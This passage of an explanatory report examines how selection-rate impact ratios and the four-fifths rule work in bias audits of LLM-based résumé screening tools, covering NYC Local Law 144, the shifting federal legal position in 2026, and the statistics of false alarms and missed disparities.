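# What selection-rate impact ratios can and cannot detect in language-model screening tools

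## What an impact ratio is and how audits of screening tools use it

An impact ratio is the rate at which a hiring procedure selects members of one group, divided by the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. US federal agencies have used it since the 1970s to decide which employers to examine more closely. It is now also the main result of the bias audits that New York City requires of employers who screen applicants with software. Those audits produce a table of ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, and readers usually compare the ratios with a threshold of 0.80.

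Some of that software now sends each résumé to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, and acts on the reply. Federal agencies devised the ratio long before such models existed, for written tests, interviews and job requirements, which stay roughly the same from one applicant to the next. How much it can reveal about an LLM depends partly on how the ratio behaves when groups are small and partly on how the model produces its answers.

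### Selection rates, scoring rates and ratios

A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the procedure advances. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer's software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women to an interview. The selection rates are 50% for men and 40% for women. The men have the higher rate, so they are the reference group, whose rate is the denominator. The women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.80, and the men's is 1.00 by definition.

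The ratio doesn't show how high the selection rates are. If the software had advanced only five men and four women, the ratio would still be 0.80, but the gap between the groups would be one percentage point instead of ten.

Some tools return a score and leave the decision to a recruiter, so auditors have no selections to count. They instead use a scoring rate, which is the share of a group's applicants who score above the median for the whole sample. If 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 45 divided by 55, or about 0.82.

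### From résumé to outcome in an LLM screening tool

In this report, a screening tool is any software that scores, ranks, advances or rejects applicants. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, lists several older kinds in *Select Issues*, an earlier guidance document on hiring algorithms. They include résumé scanners that look for keywords, chatbots that reject people who lack a fixed requirement, and video software that rates facial expressions and speech.

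To screen an application, a tool built on an LLM first assembles a prompt, which is the text that the model receives. The prompt typically contains the job description, the résumé and instructions, which might ask for a score from 0 to 100 with a one-sentence reason, or just a yes or no. The model then generates a reply one word fragment at a time, often choosing each fragment with some randomness. The tool extracts the score from the reply and compares it with a threshold that the employer or vendor has set. With a threshold of 70, an applicant who scores 74 goes through to a recruiter, and one who scores 66 gets a rejection email.

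An LLM screens applicants by a standard that, unlike a keyword scanner's list, nobody has written out in full. That standard depends on what the model learned in training and on how the prompt describes the task, and a change to either can move an applicant's score from 66 to 74.

To compute an impact ratio, an auditor needs only each applicant's sex, race or ethnicity, and outcome (or, for a scoring tool, whether the score was above the median). The calculation doesn't use the résumé, the prompt, the model version or the reason the model gave, so two tools that advance the same people for entirely different reasons have the same impact ratios.

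### The four-fifths rule and its caveats

The 0.80 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. In 1971, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, bars some practices that look neutral but exclude one group more than another. Lawyers call this disparate impact or adverse impact, and distinguish it from disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination. The agencies needed a way to tell when a difference in selection rates was large enough to pursue.

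Their answer was the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a rate above four-fifths as such evidence. A year later, the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) worked through a case in which an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios are 0.85 for Black applicants, 0.80 for Hispanic applicants and 0.75 for American Indian applicants, and only the last indicates adverse impact. A ratio of exactly 0.80, like the women's in the example above, passes.

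In the same document, the agencies wrote that the rule "is not intended as a legal definition" but is a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual. If the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider data from a longer period, or results from others who used the procedure in the same way and in similar circumstances.

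Even a ratio well below 0.80 settles only the first stage of a lawsuit. Under Title VII, as amended in 1991, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. So a tool may be lawful with a ratio of 0.60 or unlawful with a ratio of 0.90. A claim of intentional discrimination does not require a ratio.

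The distinction is easy to miss in software. Watkins and Chen (2024) trace how the ratio was adopted from employment law into toolkits for measuring algorithmic fairness, and describe the confusion that follows when developers bring the metric back to settings where the legal term has its own meaning.

Federal agencies look first at the whole selection process for a job, and if that shows no adverse impact, they usually do not examine its parts. A screening tool with a poor ratio could therefore go unexamined if later interviews evened out the overall selection rates. In 1979 the agencies also saw no duty to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men, reasoning that a neutral procedure without adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have one on a combination of them. The EEOC later moved away from this position, and *Select Issues* names Asian women as an example of a group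 on whom a tool might have an unlawful impact.

### What New York City's Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 made the impact ratio, previously an enforcement agency's rule of thumb, a published figure. The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement. It covers tools used only for early screening, but not software that searches a résumé bank for people who have not applied. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

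An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has completed a bias audit of it within the past year. Under New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York*, the auditor must at a minimum calculate a selection or scoring rate and an impact ratio for each sex, for each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the fourteen intersectional cells, the groups that sex and race or ethnicity define together. The rule comes with a worked example in which a vendor gives the auditor data from several employers. Some of its rows are these:

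| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.877 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The table for sex shows almost no difference, but the intersectional ratios go as low as 0.789. That ratio, the only one in the example below 0.80, is for a category of 17 people, less than 1% of the data. An auditor may exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data from the ratio calculations, but must justify the exclusion and still report the category's number of applicants and selection rate.

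The rules are looser about which data an audit may use than about the calculations. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that an audit should use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. Employers may pool their records, even if they hired for different types of position. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The Uniform Guidelines are stricter and accept evidence from elsewhere only when the circumstances are similar.

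An auditor may use test data if there is too little historical data for what the city calls a "statistically significant" audit. The department has set no standard for significance, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where the data came from. It forbids auditors to guess an applicant's race or sex, for instance with software that infers them from a name. Applicants whose race or sex is unknown are left out of the tables, and the published summary gives only their number (250 in the city's example).

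The city's rule sets no pass mark, at 0.80 or any other figure, and the department states that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds. In a second worked example in the rule, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and ten of its fourteen intersectional cells have ratios below 0.80. The lowest, for Asian women, is 0.33. Under Local Law 144 the employer could publish that table, give applicants the required notice and keep using the tool. Other federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, and the published table might well lead to a lawsuit under one of them.

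The employer is responsible for having the tool audited, although a vendor may commission an audit of its own product. The auditor may not work for or have a financial interest in either company.

### The Guidelines' legal position in late 2026

The federal part of this structure is losing its legal support. On June 9, 2026, in response to a question from EEOC chair Andrea Lucas, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact is unconstitutional and that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful.

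The lawyers argue that nearly every job qualification affects some group more than another, so an employer who faces liability for unequal results alone will watch the racial totals and adjust its procedures to improve them. They regard that adjustment as racial discrimination, and they hold that the government may not pressure employers into doing what it could not do itself. Their main example is New Haven's fire department, which faced a possible disparate-impact suit if it used the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better. On their reading, unequal results matter only as a sign of hidden intent. Selection procedures would be "presumptively job-related", and only an irrational or arbitrary practice could create liability. A low impact ratio would still be evidence, but an employer could rebut it far more easily.

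A group of former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, replied on July 1. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the dispute, describes their arguments. They argue that Title VII has covered more than intentional discrimination since 1964, because it also bars practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the department relies on a concurrence in the New Haven case that no other justice joined, and that it offers no evidence of the pressure it describes. They also call disparate-impact law one of the few safeguards that make employers check automated tools for unjustified barriers.

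The former officials seem to be right about the burden of proof. The Office of Legal Counsel itself says that the 1991 amendment requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job related, which is hard to reconcile with presuming that it is. The worry about incentives is more substantial, since New Haven did discard its exam results. In any case, the opinion does not amend the statute or bind the courts, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims.

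Even so, federal agencies have begun to act on it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for the federal civil service, removed references to the Guidelines from its federal hiring regulations. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the change took effect on July 31 and makes little practical difference to private employers.

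The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC scheduled a final rule for November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The rescission would take effect in January 2027, though dates on such agendas often slip. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the White House is reviewing the rescission, and as of early December 2026 no final rule appears to have followed. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. This could limit the use of impact ratios more than the rescission would, because nobody can compute them without such records.

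The commission has moved faster on the EEO-1 report, a yearly form on which large private employers count their workers by job category, race, ethnicity and sex. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the report, and it took comments until August 24. The commissioners voted 2-1 on December 8 to end the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Lucas argued that the reports raise serious constitutional concerns and that the agency can still subpoena the data it needs. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, said that discrimination would be harder to prove without the data.

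The EEO-1 report counts employees, not applicants, so ending it does not remove any data used to calculate impact ratios. The change does affect New York City, because Local Law 144 takes its sex, race and ethnicity categories from the EEO-1 form. The audit requirement still applies, but the city may need to write the categories into its own law.

### Chance, false alarms and power

The Guidelines' caveat about small numbers has a statistical basis. An audit covers only the people who happened to apply in a particular period. A tool's true selection rate for a group is the rate it would settle at over a very large number of similar applicants. The audited rate is usually close to the true rate but seldom equal to it. Statisticians call the difference sampling error, though it doesn't mean anyone made a mistake. It tends to shrink as the group grows.

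In the example where the tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the gap could be due to chance. If the tool's true rate were 45% for both groups, about one audit in six would still show a gap of ten or more people in one direction or the other. If the tool instead advanced 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, the ratio would still be 0.80, but chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 audits. In a small group, one person can also change the ratio substantially. If one more of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women in the city's smallest cell had advanced, their ratio would have been 0.90 instead of 0.79.

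An audit can raise a false alarm, flagging a disparity when the true rates are equal, or it can miss a real disparity. Its power is the probability that it flags a real disparity of a stated size. Suppose that a tool's true rates are 50% for men and 35% for women, a ratio of 0.70. With 20 applicants of each sex, ten men and seven women would typically advance. If one more woman advances by chance, the audited ratio is 0.80 and the audit flags nothing. An early study of the threshold, *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, concluded that the rule misses many cases of real discrimination and flags fair procedures a substantial fraction of the time.

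A significance test is the usual guard against false alarms. It calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal. By convention, analysts call a result statistically significant when that probability is below 5%. The gap between 50 and 40 out of 100 fails that test, while the gap between 500 and 400 out of 1,000 passes easily. The test has less power in small groups, so even a serious disparity may fail it. Significance also doesn't measure the size of a gap, since a trivial one will pass with enough applicants.

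The agencies have never fully settled when to use the four-fifths rule and when to use a significance test. In 1979 they said they would normally apply the four-fifths rule alone, except where an employer makes large numbers of selections. In *Select Issues*, the EEOC later called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" and noted that courts do not always accept it in place of a significance test. New York does not require auditors to run a significance test, so a reader of a published table may have only the ratios and the number of applicants in each group.

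## How often the four-fifths rule raises a false alarm

Even if a tool's true selection rates are equal, chance can push an audited ratio below 0.80. How often this happens depends mainly on how many people the tool selects from each group. With 50 men and 50 women, the ratio falls below 0.80 in about 26% of audits if the tool advances half the applicants, and in about 69% if it advances a tenth.

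### How far a ratio strays by chance

Suppose that a tool's true selection rate is p for both sexes, and that n₁ men and n₂ women apply. The women's audited rate divided by the men's will scatter around 1.00. Statisticians usually measure that scatter on the natural logarithm of the ratio, because the logarithm treats the two directions alike. A ratio of 0.80 has a logarithm of −0.223, and its reverse, 1.25, has a logarithm of +0.223. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is approximately:

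SE = √[ (1 − p)/(n₁p) + (1 − p)/(n₂p) ]

The first term is the men's contribution and the second is the women's. An observed rate among n applicants has a variance (its average squared deviation from the true rate) of p(1 − p)/n. The error in a ratio depends on how large each rate's error is relative to the rate itself, so we divide the variance by p², which gives (1 − p)/(np). The two groups' errors are independent, so their variances add, and the square root of the sum gives a typical deviation.

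The product np is the number of people the tool can expect to select from a group. When p is low, 1 − p is close to 1, so each term is roughly 1/(np), and a large applicant pool can be less informative than its size suggests. A group of 500 with a selection rate of 10% contributes 0.018 to the total, and a group of 50 with a rate of 50% contributes 0.020, so the two are almost equally informative.

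The size of the smaller group also limits how much a larger comparison group can reduce the standard error. With 50 men and 50 women and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.20, and about two-thirds of audits would find a ratio between 0.82 and 1.22. With 500 men and the same 50 women, the standard error falls only to 0.15. Even with an unlimited number of men, it would not fall below 0.14, and about 11% of audits would still raise a false alarm.

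### False alarms with two equal groups

The false-alarm rate depends on how many standard errors separate the 0.80 threshold from equality. That distance is 0.223 on the log scale, so with a standard error of 0.20, the threshold is 1.12 standard errors away. About 13% of a normal (bell-shaped) curve lies beyond that point on each side, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 26%.

The exact calculation takes longer but doesn't rely on a bell-curve approximation. It uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of selections when every applicant has the same independent chance. For every pair of counts, one from each group, with an impact ratio below 0.80, one multiplies the two probabilities, then adds the products to get the probability of a false alarm.

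| True selection rate | Applicants per group | Expected selections per group | Standard error | False alarms (approximate) | False alarms (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 0.20 | 26% | 26% |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 0.60 | 71% | 69% |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 0.19 | 24% | 24% |

The 69% is less surprising when you count the people selected. If the tool advances five of the 50 men, it has to advance four, five or six of the women to avoid a flag. Any other number puts one sex's selection rate below four-fifths of the other's.

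The approximation works well in these four cases but poorly when the expected number of selections per group is close to one. With ten applicants per group and a true selection rate of 10%, it gives a false-alarm rate of 87%, while the exact rate is 69%. The tool selects the same number from both groups in 31% of these audits, including 12% in which it selects nobody and there is no ratio to compute. As the expected number of selections approaches zero, the approximate false-alarm rate approaches 100%, while the exact rate approaches zero.

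These percentages count flags against either sex. Nobody chooses the reference group beforehand, so whichever group happens to do better becomes the denominator. The rule therefore raises a flag when the women's rate is below 0.80 of the men's and also when it is above 1.25 times the men's. Statisticians would call this a two-sided test. An auditor who fixed men as the reference group before seeing the data, and looked only for harm to women, would have half as many false alarms, or 13% and 34% for the two groups of 50. (With more than two groups, the highest rate is more likely to be a lucky one, and false alarms become more common still.)

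A false-alarm rate of 26% means that the rule flags 26% of fair tools. The share of flagged tools that are fair also depends on how many tools have real disparities, which an audit of one tool cannot show. Follett and Welch (1983) make the same point about significance tests in *Testing for Discrimination in Employment Practices*. A 5% threshold describes how often chance would produce a statistically significant gap if an employer treated the groups equally, but it does not directly measure how probable equal treatment is.

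### When the number of places is fixed

The binomial calculation suits a tool that advances everyone who scores at least 70, because one applicant's score doesn't affect whether another passes. It fits less well when a tool ranks applicants and sends the top 50 to a recruiter, because the number of places is fixed, so when more men advance, fewer women do.

In 1979 the journal *Management Science* published two analyses of the rule that make different assumptions on this point. Greenberg's *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* assumes that each group has its own probability of passing. Greenberg worked out the chances of false alarms and missed disparities for two and three groups over a range of true passing rates. The paper also gives the number of applicants each group needs for the lowest observed rate to be expected to satisfy the rule when up to ten groups have equal true rates.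 Boardman's *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* instead assumes that the employer fills a fixed number of places, and computes the exact probabilities of the same two errors.

When the number of places is fixed, the false-alarm rate can change sharply from one total to the next. If 50 men and 50 women with equal chances compete for 50 places, a split of 27 to 23 gives a ratio of 0.85 and passes, but 28 to 22 gives 0.79 and fails. A split at least that uneven occurs by chance 32% of the time. With 49 places and chances still equal, a split of 27 to 22 gives 0.81 and passes, and the false-alarm rate drops to 23%. The 26% in the table is in effect an average over the totals that might occur when the number of places is not fixed.

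Boardman later summarised the result with Vining and McPhillips in *Use of Statistical Evidence in Employment Discrimination Litigation*. They write that the four-fifths rule has a high probability of false alarms in small samples and a high probability of misses in large ones. In their account, the rule flags a disparity more readily than a significance test when an employer selects few people, the two coincide at about 200 selections, and the significance test flags disparities more readily above that number.

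The figure of 200 is a fair middle value, but the crossover, where the ratio alone has the same 5% false-alarm rate as the test, depends on the selection rate. For two groups of equal size, the standard error formula puts it at about 154 selections in total when the tool advances half its applicants, and about 278 when it advances a tenth. That takes about 154 applicants per group in the first case and about 1,390 in the second. A tool that picks a handful of interviewees from hundreds of applications may not reach the crossover within a year.

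### Simulated hiring with a small minority group

Applicant groups are rarely equal in size. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated pools of 200, 400 and 2,000 applicants with varying shares of minority applicants. Each simulated employer used two successive hurdles, such as a test and then an interview. In the first study, both groups' scores came from identical populations, so any adverse impact was a false alarm.

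In simulations by Roth and colleagues, the rule raised a false alarm 10% to 35% of the time when the pool had 200 applicants, 24 of them (12%) from the minority, and the selection ratios were 0.30 or 0.10. False alarms were most common in pools of 200 to 400 with fewer than 50 hires. These percentages are lower than the 69% in the table partly because Roth and colleagues counted only flags where the protected group had the lower selection rate. If only those flags count, the standard error formula gives a false alarm rate of about 25% for groups of 24 and 176 applicants and an overall selection rate of 30%.

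In a second study, Roth and colleagues gave the simulated groups the score differences that earlier research had found on real selection procedures. Employers who used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview now violated the rule about 75% of the time. Most of those flags reflected real differences in the groups' scores, so they were not false alarms in the statistical sense. But an auditor who sees only a ratio of 0.70 can't tell whether it is a false alarm. The researchers point out that a violation may reflect chance, a true difference in scores, an unfair process or some mixture of them.

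### Requiring a significance test as well

The rule's designers had two reasons for not relying on significance tests. According to Roth and colleagues, the technical committee that first suggested the four-fifths threshold thought that statistical testing might be too difficult for many of the people who would have to enforce the rule. The agencies themselves, in EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, cited the low power of such tests when an employer selects few people.

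The usual test for two groups is the two-proportion z-test. It divides the gap between the observed rates, r₁ and r₂, by the gap that chance would typically produce if the true rates were equal:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[ r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here r is the selection rate for both groups combined, which is the best estimate of the common true rate. The gap is significant at the usual 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In one of the agencies' examples, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The combined rate is 50%, the typical chance gap is 9.7 percentage points and the observed gap is 30 points, so z is 3.1 and the gap is significant.

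Follett and Welch explain the logic of the significance test by drawing slips of paper from a hat. In their example, a firm promotes 44 of 80 white employees and six of 20 Black employees, a gap of 25 percentage points. Fifty slips marked "promoted" and 50 marked "not promoted" are mixed in the hat, and 20 are drawn to stand for the Black employees. Over many repetitions, the share of draws in which the two groups' promotion rates differ by at least 25 points is the probability that the test estimates. For these figures z is exactly 2.0, just enough to count as statistically significant. An exact count of the possible draws gives a probability of about 8%, so the z-test flags groups of this size slightly too often.

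Adding a significance test removes most false alarms where the ratio alone raises many. If an audit flags a disparity only when the ratio is below 0.80 and z is beyond 1.96, the false-alarm rate for two groups of 50 falls from 26% to about 6% at a selection rate of 50%, and from 69% to about 5% at a selection rate of 10%. For two groups of 500, it falls from 24% to about 5% at a selection rate of 10%, but does not change at 50%, where any ratio below 0.80 is already significant. Roth and colleagues also found markedly fewer false alarms in moderately sized samples when they added a test.

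*Employee Selection Procedures*, guidance from the Labor Department's contractor-compliance office (OFCCP) last updated in July 2019, treats a ratio below 0.80 as an initial indicator of adverse impact. The office generally would not pursue a case unless the disparity was also statistically and practically significant. It normally used a z-test with a threshold of 2.0 for pools of 30 or more, and an exact test for smaller pools.

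The z-test discards real disparities along with chance ones. When a tool selects ten people in total from two groups of 50, the difference is significant only if the split is at least as uneven as eight to two, an impact ratio of 0.25. Collins and Morris (2008) judged in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* that significance testing has limited value for small samples because of its low power.

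Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, warn employers that a nonsignificant result does not show that the true selection rates are equal, and that a significant one does not identify the cause of the difference. They also describe Shoben's 1978 proposal to replace the four-fifths rule with a significance test. This would hold the false alarm rate near 5% regardless of the number of applicants, but with 500 applicants per group and a 50% selection rate, it would raise the rate from 0.05% to 5%. Requiring both a ratio below four-fifths and a significant difference avoids this increase.

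The Guidelines don't consistently require both a ratio below 0.80 and a statistically significant difference, since a significant difference may count as adverse impact even when the ratio is above 0.80. A significance test can therefore add flags as well as remove them, and an auditor who reports one should state which it was meant to do.

### Checking whether one hire reverses the result

The agencies also described a check that requires no statistical test. In their example, an employer hired 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and three of 20 Black applicants (15%), for a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the rates would have been 20% for Black applicants and 18.75% for white applicants. Because one different choice would have put Black applicants ahead, the agencies considered it generally inappropriate to take enforcement action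 or demand evidence that the procedure was valid.

If the employer has 19 places to fill and every applicant has an equal chance, the result passes the four-fifths rule only when four Black and 15 white applicants are hired. Every other result puts one group's selection rate below 80% of the other's, so the false-alarm rate is 76%. The one-hire check cancels the flag when there are three Black hires, which lowers the rate to about 52%. Requiring a significant z-test would lower it to about 6%.

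The check reduces only false alarms of harm to Black applicants, from 44% to 21%, while those of harm to white applicants stay at 32%. For example, when five Black applicants are hired, the white selection rate is 17.5% and the Black rate is 25%, a ratio of 0.70. Moving one job to a white applicant does not put the white rate ahead, so the false alarm remains. One hire changes the selection rate by five percentage points in a group of 20 but by little more than one point in a group of 80, so moving one job reverses the order more easily when the smaller group is slightly behind.

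Vining and colleagues say the check makes little difference in practice, which is nearly true for groups of equal size. It then cancels a flag only if the two groups differ by exactly one selection. With 50 applicants in each group and a 10% selection rate, it lowers the false alarm rate from 69% to 61%. At a 50% selection rate it removes no false alarms, because a difference of one selection is too small to trigger the rule. In the agencies' example, however, it removes almost a third of the false alarms.

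The check also misses some real disparities. If the employer's true rates were 20% for white applicants and 15% for Black applicants, the most likely result would be 16 white hires and three Black hires, the same result that the check does not count as adverse impact. The agencies addressed this by waiting for more data and treating the lower rate as adverse impact if it persisted.

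## Which real disparities the ratio misses

An audit can miss a real disparity if it covers too few people, because chance can hide the difference between the groups. It can also miss one if the tool's true impact ratio is above 0.80, however many people the audit covers. For example, a tool that rejects 3% of men and 10% of women has a ratio of 0.93 and would pass.

### How many applicants an audit needs

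Suppose that n men and n women apply, and that the tool's true selection rates are p₁ for men and p₂ for women. The gap in the audited rates will scatter around the true gap with a standard error of:

SE = √[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ]

The z-test flags a gap of more than about 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, chance would push the audited gap below the threshold half the time. An audit with 80% power, the usual target, needs a true gap that is 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true gap must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

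n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For true rates of 50% and 40%, this is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 applicants in each group. (Pooling the two groups' rates to set the z-test's threshold raises this slightly, to 388.) With only 100 applicants of each sex, the power is about 30%, so the audit would miss this disparity about 70% of the time.

| True selection rates | Gap in percentage points | Impact ratio | Applicants per group for 80% power |
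|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 35% | 15 | 0.70 | 167 |
| 50% and 40% | 10 | 0.80 | 385 |
| 10% and 8% | 2 | 0.80 | 3,200 |
| 50% and 47% | 3 | 0.94 | 4,350 |
| 50% and 49% | 1 | 0.98 | 39,000 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of applicants needed to detect it, because the formula squares the gap. Some résumé experiments on LLMs have measured gaps of one to three percentage points, which would take thousands or tens of thousands of applicants per group to detect at these rates. Even with an unlimited number of men, an audit would need about 190 women to detect a difference between true rates of 50% and 40%.

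In very small groups, even the largest possible disparity may not be statistically significant, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows by calculating how large a disparity must be to count as significant in a group of a given size. For example, if a tool advances half of all applicants, it could reject all four members of a group and the result would not be significant at the 5% level, because this would happen by chance about 6% of the time. If the tool advances a tenth of applicants, it would have to reject everyone in a group of at least 29 before the probability fell below 5%.

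A lawsuit over drug tests in the Boston Police Department shows how a disparity can be hard to see in one year's data. The department tested officers' and cadets' hair for cocaine from 1999 to 2006. It tested roughly 500 Black and 1,300 white employees each year, and the racial difference was statistically significant in only three of the eight years, according to the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Over all eight years, 55 of 4,222 tests of Black employees were positive, compared with 30 of 10,835 tests of white employees, a difference of more than seven standard errors. The department objected that the results were not independent because many people had taken the test in several years, but the court found that the department had not developed this argument.

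### A true ratio at or near the threshold

If a tool's true impact ratio is exactly 0.80, auditors who use the four-fifths rule alone will flag it about half the time, because the audited ratio is about as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. A larger sample narrows the range of audited ratios but doesn't change how often the tool is flagged. With true selection rates of 50% and 40% and 385 applicants per group, 95% of audits would find a ratio between about 0.68 and 0.94. With 10,000 per group, the range would be about 0.78 to 0.83.

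A true ratio slightly below the threshold is also hard to detect. When men's true selection rate is 50%, flagging a true ratio of 0.70 in 80% of audits takes about 110 applicants per group. A ratio of 0.75 takes about 450 per group, and a ratio of 0.79 takes about 11,300.

When the true ratio is above 0.80, a larger sample makes the rule more likely to miss a real disparity. If the true selection rates are 50% and 42.5%, for example, the ratio is 0.85. With 100 applicants per group, the rule flags this disparity about 35% of the time, because chance often pushes the audited ratio below 0.80. With 1,000 per group, it flags the disparity only about 11% of the time. The same increase in sample size raises the power of the z-test from 19% to 92%.

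### How the ratio depends on the selection rate

The impact ratio equals one minus the gap divided by the higher selection rate. The same gap therefore gives a ratio close to one when a tool advances most applicants and a much lower ratio when it advances few. The table below shows this for five pairs of true rates and lists the corresponding rejection rates.

| Selection rates | Gap in percentage points | Impact ratio | Rejection rates | How many times as often the tool rejects the lower group |
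|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 57% | 3 | 0.95 | 40% and 43% | 1.08 |
| 6% and 3% | 3 | 0.50 | 94% and 97% | 1.03 |
| 97% and 90% | 7 | 0.93 | 3% and 10% | 3.33 |
| 90% and 73% | 17 | 0.81 | 10% and 27% | 2.70 |
| 2% and 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 98% and 98.5% | 1.01 |

In each of the first two rows, 30 of every 1,000 women lose a place they would have had if women advanced at the men's rate. The rule flags only the second row, where a woman has half a man's chance of advancing, compared with 95% in the first. That difference could justify treating the two rows differently, but not for someone who wants to know how many people a tool has harmed.

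The rule allows a gap of up to a fifth of the higher selection rate. That is one percentage point if the tool advances 5% of men, ten points if it advances half and 19 points if it advances 95%. The allowed gap is therefore widest for tools meant to reject only clearly unsuitable applicants. Such a tool could reject 3% of men and 22% of women and still pass.

An employer can also change the ratio by moving the score threshold, without changing how the tool scores anyone. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If 90% of men pass the threshold, 86% of women do, and the ratio is 0.96. If 50% of men pass, 42% of women do, and the ratio is 0.84. If 10% of men pass, 6.9% of women do, and the ratio is 0.69. So the same model would pass an audit at an employer with a lenient threshold but fail if the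 threshold were strict.

### Selection rates or rejection rates

If auditors applied the four-fifths rule to rejection rates, the third row of the table would change from passing to failing, because the men's rejection rate of 3% is less than a third of the women's 10%. The second row would change from failing to passing, because its rejection rates of 94% and 97% are almost equal. The result can therefore depend on whether auditors count selections or rejections, even though each count follows directly from the other.

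In the Boston case, the two courts disagreed on whether this mattered. About 98.7% of Black employees' tests and 99.7% of white employees' tests were negative, a ratio of 0.99. But Black employees' tests were positive about 4.7 times as often. The trial judge relied on the pass rates and ruled for the department. According to a law firm blog post by Califano and Kappelman (2012), he rejected the comparison of failure rates because the EEOC had written its rule for selection rates, not exclusion rates.

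The First Circuit reversed that part of the ruling. To show what the trial judge's approach would allow, it imagined a police department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers that adopts a policy and fires 90 Black officers and no white ones under it. The share who keep their jobs is 82% for Black officers and 100% for white officers, so the policy passes. But if the same department gave raises to 12 white officers and three Black officers, the ratio would be 0.60 and the raises would fail. The court did not think switching to firing rates solved the problem, because firing a single Black officer would then count as a disparate impact.

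In the EEOC's 1979 answers, the federal agencies considered an employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record. They assumed for illustration that this would exclude 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants, which gives selection rates of 90% and 96% and a ratio of about 0.94. The agencies said they would still treat the policy as having an adverse impact, because the national data behind it were extensive and Hispanic applicants were two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. An auditor who reports only whether each ratio is above 0.80 leaves out this exception.

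### Three decision rules on the same cases

An auditor might flag a tool when the ratio is below 0.80, when the gap is statistically significant, or only when both conditions hold. The next table gives the approximate probability that each rule flags a tool, for the same true rates and numbers of applicants. The tool in the first row is fair.

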